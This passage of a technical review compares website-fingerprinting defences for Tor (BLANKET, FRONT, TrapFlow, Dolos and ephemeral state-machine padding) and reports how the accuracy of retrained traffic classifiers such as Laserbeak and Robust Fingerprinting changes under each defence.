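BLANKET lowered the accuracy of the retrained classifiers by less than half a percentage point, even though the version with only dummy packets had a bandwidth overhead of 85%. Less padding than this had caused errors on nearly every trace when the classifier had never seen perturbed traffic.

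The three older classifiers recovered as fully as Robust Fingerprinting, so retraining, rather than the switch to packet counts, defeated BLANKET. Shen and colleagues also fitted the perturbations to each type of classifier, which should have helped the defence. They could only approximate this for Robust Fingerprinting, because BLANKET requires a classifier that reads individual packets. The perturbations used against Robust Fingerprinting may therefore have been weaker than they could have been, but this doesn't affect the results for the other three.

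These results are very different from those of Nasr and colleagues, whose retraining brought Deep Fingerprinting back to only 24% at an overhead of 11%. A larger perturbation should be harder to overcome, so the amount of padding can't explain the gap. Nasr and colleagues probably fitted new perturbations to the retrained classifier, which a Tor user could not do. Mathews and colleagues also tested retraining and got much the same result as this test, so two independent groups have now found that BLANKET gives little protection against an eavesdropper who can train on the kind of perturbation the user applies.

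FRONT did much better than BLANKET against the older classifiers, although it doesn't try to exploit their weaknesses. It used somewhat more padding, with an overhead of 103%, but the difference seems too small to explain the 21-point gap in Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy. An optimised perturbation probably loses its advantage once training has removed the weakness it exploits, whereas random padding still hides some of the original traffic. The new description did matter against FRONT, where Robust Fingerprinting was 8.5 points more accurate than the best of the older classifiers.

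Mathews and colleagues re-evaluated nine recent defences and judged TrafficSliver, which splits a connection across several paths, the most effective at a reasonable overhead. Robust Fingerprinting then identified the website in 79.7% of visits under one version of TrafficSliver and 95.7% under another. A new classifier can therefore quickly change a defence's ranking.

Shen and colleagues also designed a defence against Robust Fingerprinting. It prepares patterns in advance by storing the stretches of past traffic that most help the classifier recognise each website. During a live visit, it adds and delays packets to imitate stretches from a different website. The defence reduced the accuracy of Robust Fingerprinting to 52.6% and that of Var-CNN to 27.7%, with 73% bandwidth overhead and 14% longer loading times. A simpler method, padding the number of packets in each window up to a power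 of two, left Robust Fingerprinting's accuracy at 98.6%. The researchers describe their defence as preliminary because they did not consider eavesdroppers who adapt to it.

### Smaller patches, and a trap for retraining

Later patch defences were mostly designed to use less padding than Dolos. One from 2022 gives over 97% protection with less than 5% overhead, and its patches still work almost two months later. Another has no target label and concentrates its dummy packets in the parts of a trace that most influence the classifier. At 20% overhead, it reduces the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting to 10.8% and that of Var-CNN to 15.5%. These results further support the claim that patterns computed in advance work on new visits. They don't show how well the patches would work against a classifier that counts packets.

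Liang, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *TrapFlow*, tried to exploit the eavesdropper's retraining. Their defence inserts bursts of incoming dummy packets, which serve as a trigger like those in the backdoored image classifiers described earlier. For example, the defender might first add the trigger only to visits to one website, such as Google. If the eavesdropper trains on these visits, the classifier learns to associate the trigger with Google. The defender can then add the trigger to visits to other websites, and the classifier will label them "Google" too. The trigger should also confuse a classifier trained only on clean traffic.

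TrapFlow's trigger varies somewhat from trace to trace. One version uses the whole trace to position the bursts, which is impossible on live traffic. The practical version positions them at random and uses a small neural network to set the length of each burst from the packets that have already passed. Liang and colleagues trained this network on one collection of traces and tested the defence on another. They trained it to make the altered sequence as different as possible from the original, without fitting it to any particular classifier.

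With an overhead of about 71%, TrapFlow's trigger reduced the accuracy of four classifiers trained on clean traffic from 98–99% to 10.8–17.1%. When the eavesdropper's training data included the trigger, accuracy was between 2.8% and 6.7%, depending on the classifier and the version of TrapFlow.

This second result depends on an unusual form of retraining, in which only visits to the target website carried the trigger. An eavesdropper who ran the defence on all 95 websites, as in the tests by Shen and colleagues, would have correctly labelled examples of the trigger from every site. The trigger would then no longer indicate a particular site, and the classifier could learn to ignore it. An eavesdropper should be able to collect such examples, because Liang and colleagues propose adding the trigger to all traffic from protected sites. The low accuracy after retraining is therefore not comparable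 with the figures for BLANKET or Dolos.

Liang and colleagues tested several countermeasures. In the most effective one, they took a classifier that had learned the trigger and trained it further on a small amount of clean traffic. This raised accuracy against the practical version to between 21.3% and 28.5%. A redesigned trigger, which also imitates some statistics of the target website, brought accuracy back below 10%.

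Part of TrapFlow's effect may come from the amount of padding. The stronger version inserts 20,000 dummy packets in seven bursts, an average of about 2,860 per burst. Two such bursts contain more packets than Deep Fingerprinting normally reads, so much of the real page load may never reach the classifier. Liang and colleagues report an overhead of 73.7%, which implies an average of about 27,000 real packets per visit. The overhead will be far higher for users whose visits contain far fewer packets.

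Liang and colleagues also tested TrapFlow on the real Tor network, unlike in the experiments on Dolos and BLANKET's packet directions. They ran the defence through a private bridge and collected visits to 100 websites. The defence reduced Robust Fingerprinting's accuracy from 85.6% to 6.6% and Deep Fingerprinting's from 89.2% to 2.2%, while increasing loading times by only 1.2%. The bandwidth overhead is unclear because the results table gives 103.5% and the text gives 63.4%. The test shows that a system can insert large bursts into live traffic without much delay, but it does not resolve the problem with the retraining test.

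### A different defence for every connection

A user could change the pattern so often that the eavesdropper can never train on the right one, instead of looking for one very effective pattern. In *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*, Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues search for large numbers of adequate defences and use each one for a single connection. They compare these defences to the temporary keys that encrypted connections use. The method for making the defences is public, but the eavesdropper doesn't know which one a given connection will use.

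Each defence consists of small programs called state machines, with at least one running at each end of the protected connection. A machine has a few states and moves between them at random in response to events such as a packet arriving. Depending on the state, it may send a dummy packet after a random wait or briefly hold back outgoing traffic. For example, a machine might respond to an incoming packet by waiting 300 milliseconds and sending a dummy, then move to a state in which it does nothing until the next outgoing packet. Two page loads with the same machine will produce different padding, because the machine reacts to the traffic and makes random choices.

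Pulls and colleagues generate the machines at random. For the defences that only add padding, the search works as follows:

1. A random seed determines a machine for each end, with three or four states and random waiting times and transitions.
2. A simulator runs the pair on 15 or 16 recorded page loads.
3. The search keeps the pair if the average amount of extra traffic falls within set limits, and otherwise tries again.
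4. After finding 1,000 pairs, it makes new defences by combining one or two of the machines at each end, and checks the overhead again.

They made 100,000 defences in this way, and it took an average of 1.28 attempts to find a combination that met the limits. With 1,000 machines, there are 1,000 single choices and 499,500 pairs at each end, which gives 500,500 × 500,500, or about 250 billion, possible defences. If the search had combined up to five machines at each end, there would have been almost 7 × 10²⁵.

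These numbers are far larger than the 72,000 patches computed for Dolos, but an ephemeral defence has to meet a much weaker requirement. Unlike a Dolos patch, it has no target and only has to keep bandwidth use and delay acceptable. Defences are not tested individually against a classifier. Pulls and colleagues used two classifiers, Deep Fingerprinting and Robust Fingerprinting, to tune the general settings of the search, and they measured protection only over the whole collection. The 250 billion combinations are therefore not evidence that the supply of patches for a chosen wrong label is unlimited.

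The simpler requirement makes the defences quick to produce. Deriving one from its seed took about 44 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with many seconds for a Dolos patch, so a user can have a new defence for every connection.

### How much eavesdroppers learn from many defences

The main test used 19,000 traces of visits to 95 websites, with a randomly chosen defence for each trace. Pulls and colleagues trained each classifier in two ways. The standard training made 30 passes through the data. In the long training, a trace received a new defence each time it came up, and training continued until accuracy on separate validation traces had not improved for 32 passes.

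They included Laserbeak, a 2024 classifier that combines six descriptions of a trace and uses attention, which relates distant parts of the trace. They also tested Laserbeak without attention, and a version of Deep Fingerprinting with Laserbeak's richer inputs. The table gives the accuracy of all five classifiers.

| Classifier | No defence, long training | Padding, standard training | Padding, long training | Padding and delays, standard training | Padding and delays, long training |
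|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 92.7% | 39.7% | 71.1% | 10.2% | 29.2% |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 94.7% | 46.6% | 67.0% | 14.7% | 24.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting, richer inputs | 95.8% | 62.3% | 90.9% | 21.8% | 69.6% |
| Laserbeak | 96.5% | 75.2% | 93.5% | 25.2% | 71.8% |
| Laserbeak without attention | 97.1% | 74.2% | 92.4% | 26.0% | 78.3% |

Eavesdroppers who train on many defences recover most of their accuracy when the defences only add padding. After long training, the classifier Laserbeak came within three percentage points of its accuracy on undefended traffic, even though the padding increased bandwidth by 59%. It still learned what the defences had in common when the defence changed for every connection.

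Adding delays helped considerably. The best classifier was still wrong on more than a fifth of visits, and the two used for tuning were wrong on at least 70%. But these defences added 98% to the bandwidth and 68% to the loading time. Tamaraw, an older defence that sends packets at a constant rate, kept every classifier's accuracy below 45% even after long training. It added 129% to the bandwidth and 73% to the loading time.

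Robust Fingerprinting was, surprisingly, the least accurate of the five classifiers after long training on both kinds of ephemeral defence. Delays move packets from one slot to another, which weakens a classifier that relies on counts, but that doesn't explain why Robust Fingerprinting did poorly against padding alone. Pulls and colleagues had tuned the search against Robust Fingerprinting and Deep Fingerprinting, the two classifiers that did worst. The tuning may have made the defences look stronger than they are against other classifiers, so Laserbeak, which was not used in the tuning, is the fairer test.

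All 100,000 defences came from the same 1,000 machines at each end, and each machine would appear very roughly twenty times in a single pass through the training traces. Recognising a new combination of familiar machines is easier than recognising a new machine, so these results alone don't show how well a classifier would handle new machines.

### Training on one defence and testing on another

Pulls and colleagues also tested each trained classifier on defences it had not seen. The table gives Laserbeak's accuracy after long training. The second ephemeral set came from a separate search with different settings, and its test also simulated a more restricted network connection. Interspace is an earlier padding defence that its designer partly evolved with a genetic algorithm, using Deep Fingerprinting to evaluate the candidates.

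| Defence in training | No defence | Ephemeral padding | Second ephemeral set | Interspace | FRONT | Tamaraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Ephemeral padding | 91% | 94% | 92% | 93% | 34% | 1% |
| Interspace | 41% | 15% | 8% | 96% | 4% | 1% |
| FRONT | 56% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 96% | 1% |

A classifier trained only on undefended traffic was 2% accurate against ephemeral padding, a protection rate of 98%. These padding machines had no target and were not individually optimised against any classifier. High protection against an unprepared classifier is therefore weak evidence that a search has found an especially effective pattern, at least when the overhead is this large. The evidence is stronger when the padding is light. BLANKET's 92% error rate at 11% overhead is harder to attribute to the mere presence of dummy packets, although that classifier was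 also unprepared.

A classifier trained on ephemeral padding was almost as accurate on new padding machines. It reached 92% accuracy on the second set and 93% on Interspace, a defence produced by other methods. By the stricter standard used throughout this subject, these defences differ in form but have the same effect against an eavesdropper who has trained on a wide enough variety.

The reverse was not true. A classifier trained on Interspace was only 15% accurate against ephemeral padding, and one trained on FRONT did no better than one trained without any defences. Pulls and colleagues made 100,000 versions of each, the same number as for the ephemeral defences, but the number of patterns is a very poor guide to their variety. The FRONT versions evidently covered a much narrower range, so training on them helped little against other defences.

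Even broad training did not prepare a classifier for every defence. The classifier trained on ephemeral padding was only 34% accurate against FRONT, and its 1% accuracy against Tamaraw was about the same as guessing. An eavesdropper who knew about these defences could train on them too, and Laserbeak was then 96% accurate against FRONT and 39% against Tamaraw. A user might therefore gain from switching to a very different defence, but only until the eavesdropper collects examples of it.

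### Other traffic and everyday use

A defence's settings may suit one collection of traces better than another. Pulls and colleagues kept theirs unchanged for a second collection, which had 100 visits to the front page of each of 100 websites. With only standard training, Laserbeak was 87.9% accurate against the padding defences and 55.5% accurate against those with delays, compared with 75.2% and 25.2% on the first collection. The eavesdropper's task was easier on the second collection because the first mixed visits to ten different pages of each website. It is therefore hard to compare protection rates from different collections, even for the same defence.

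The defences with delays also worked on video traffic. An eavesdropper can identify which film someone is streaming from the pattern of the download. Without a defence, two classifiers did this almost perfectly for 100 films. With the ephemeral defences, which the researchers had searched for and tuned using website traffic, accuracy fell to 19.3% and 24.6%. The classifiers had trained on defended videos, but not with the long procedure that had weakened the defences so much in the website tests. The bandwidth overhead was 134%.

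This result extends the first claim beyond new visits to a new kind of input. However, the pattern is pre-computed only in a loose sense. The machines' rules are set in advance, but the machines respond to traffic as it passes, so the positions of the dummy packets depend on the connection.

At the time of publication, the VPN provider Mullvad had offered the method as an optional feature for about a year, and thousands of people used it daily. When a user connects, Mullvad's servers choose a defence from a large database and send it to them. This shows that frequent changes of defence are practical. However, the accuracy figures all come from simulations, and they don't measure how well the deployed version protects its users, because that version has different settings and carries every kind of internet traffic.

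### Dolos against the rebuilt classifiers

Dolos does not appear in the comparisons by Shen and colleagues or Pulls and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues cite it without testing it. Pulls and colleagues left out all defences based on adversarial perturbations. They argue that such defences usually assume an eavesdropper who doesn't adapt, and that they work only against certain kinds of classifier.

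The first objection is not justified for Dolos, which still gave 87% protection when Shan and colleagues let the eavesdropper train on many secrets. The second objection is stronger, because those eavesdroppers used only packet directions. The experiments therefore don't show whether Robust Fingerprinting or Laserbeak could exploit the timing of the dummy packets.

The long training in the ephemeral tests also raises a doubt about the 87%. Laserbeak's accuracy against ephemeral padding rose from 75% to 94% when it could train on a fresh defence at every step. An eavesdropper who gave every training trace a new Dolos secret might gain in the same way. But unlike random padding, different Dolos secrets push the same site's traces towards different targets, which could leave the traces of different sites hard to tell apart however long the training lasts. Running Laserbeak on Dolos traffic,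 with a new secret for every trace and realistic packet times, would answer the question.
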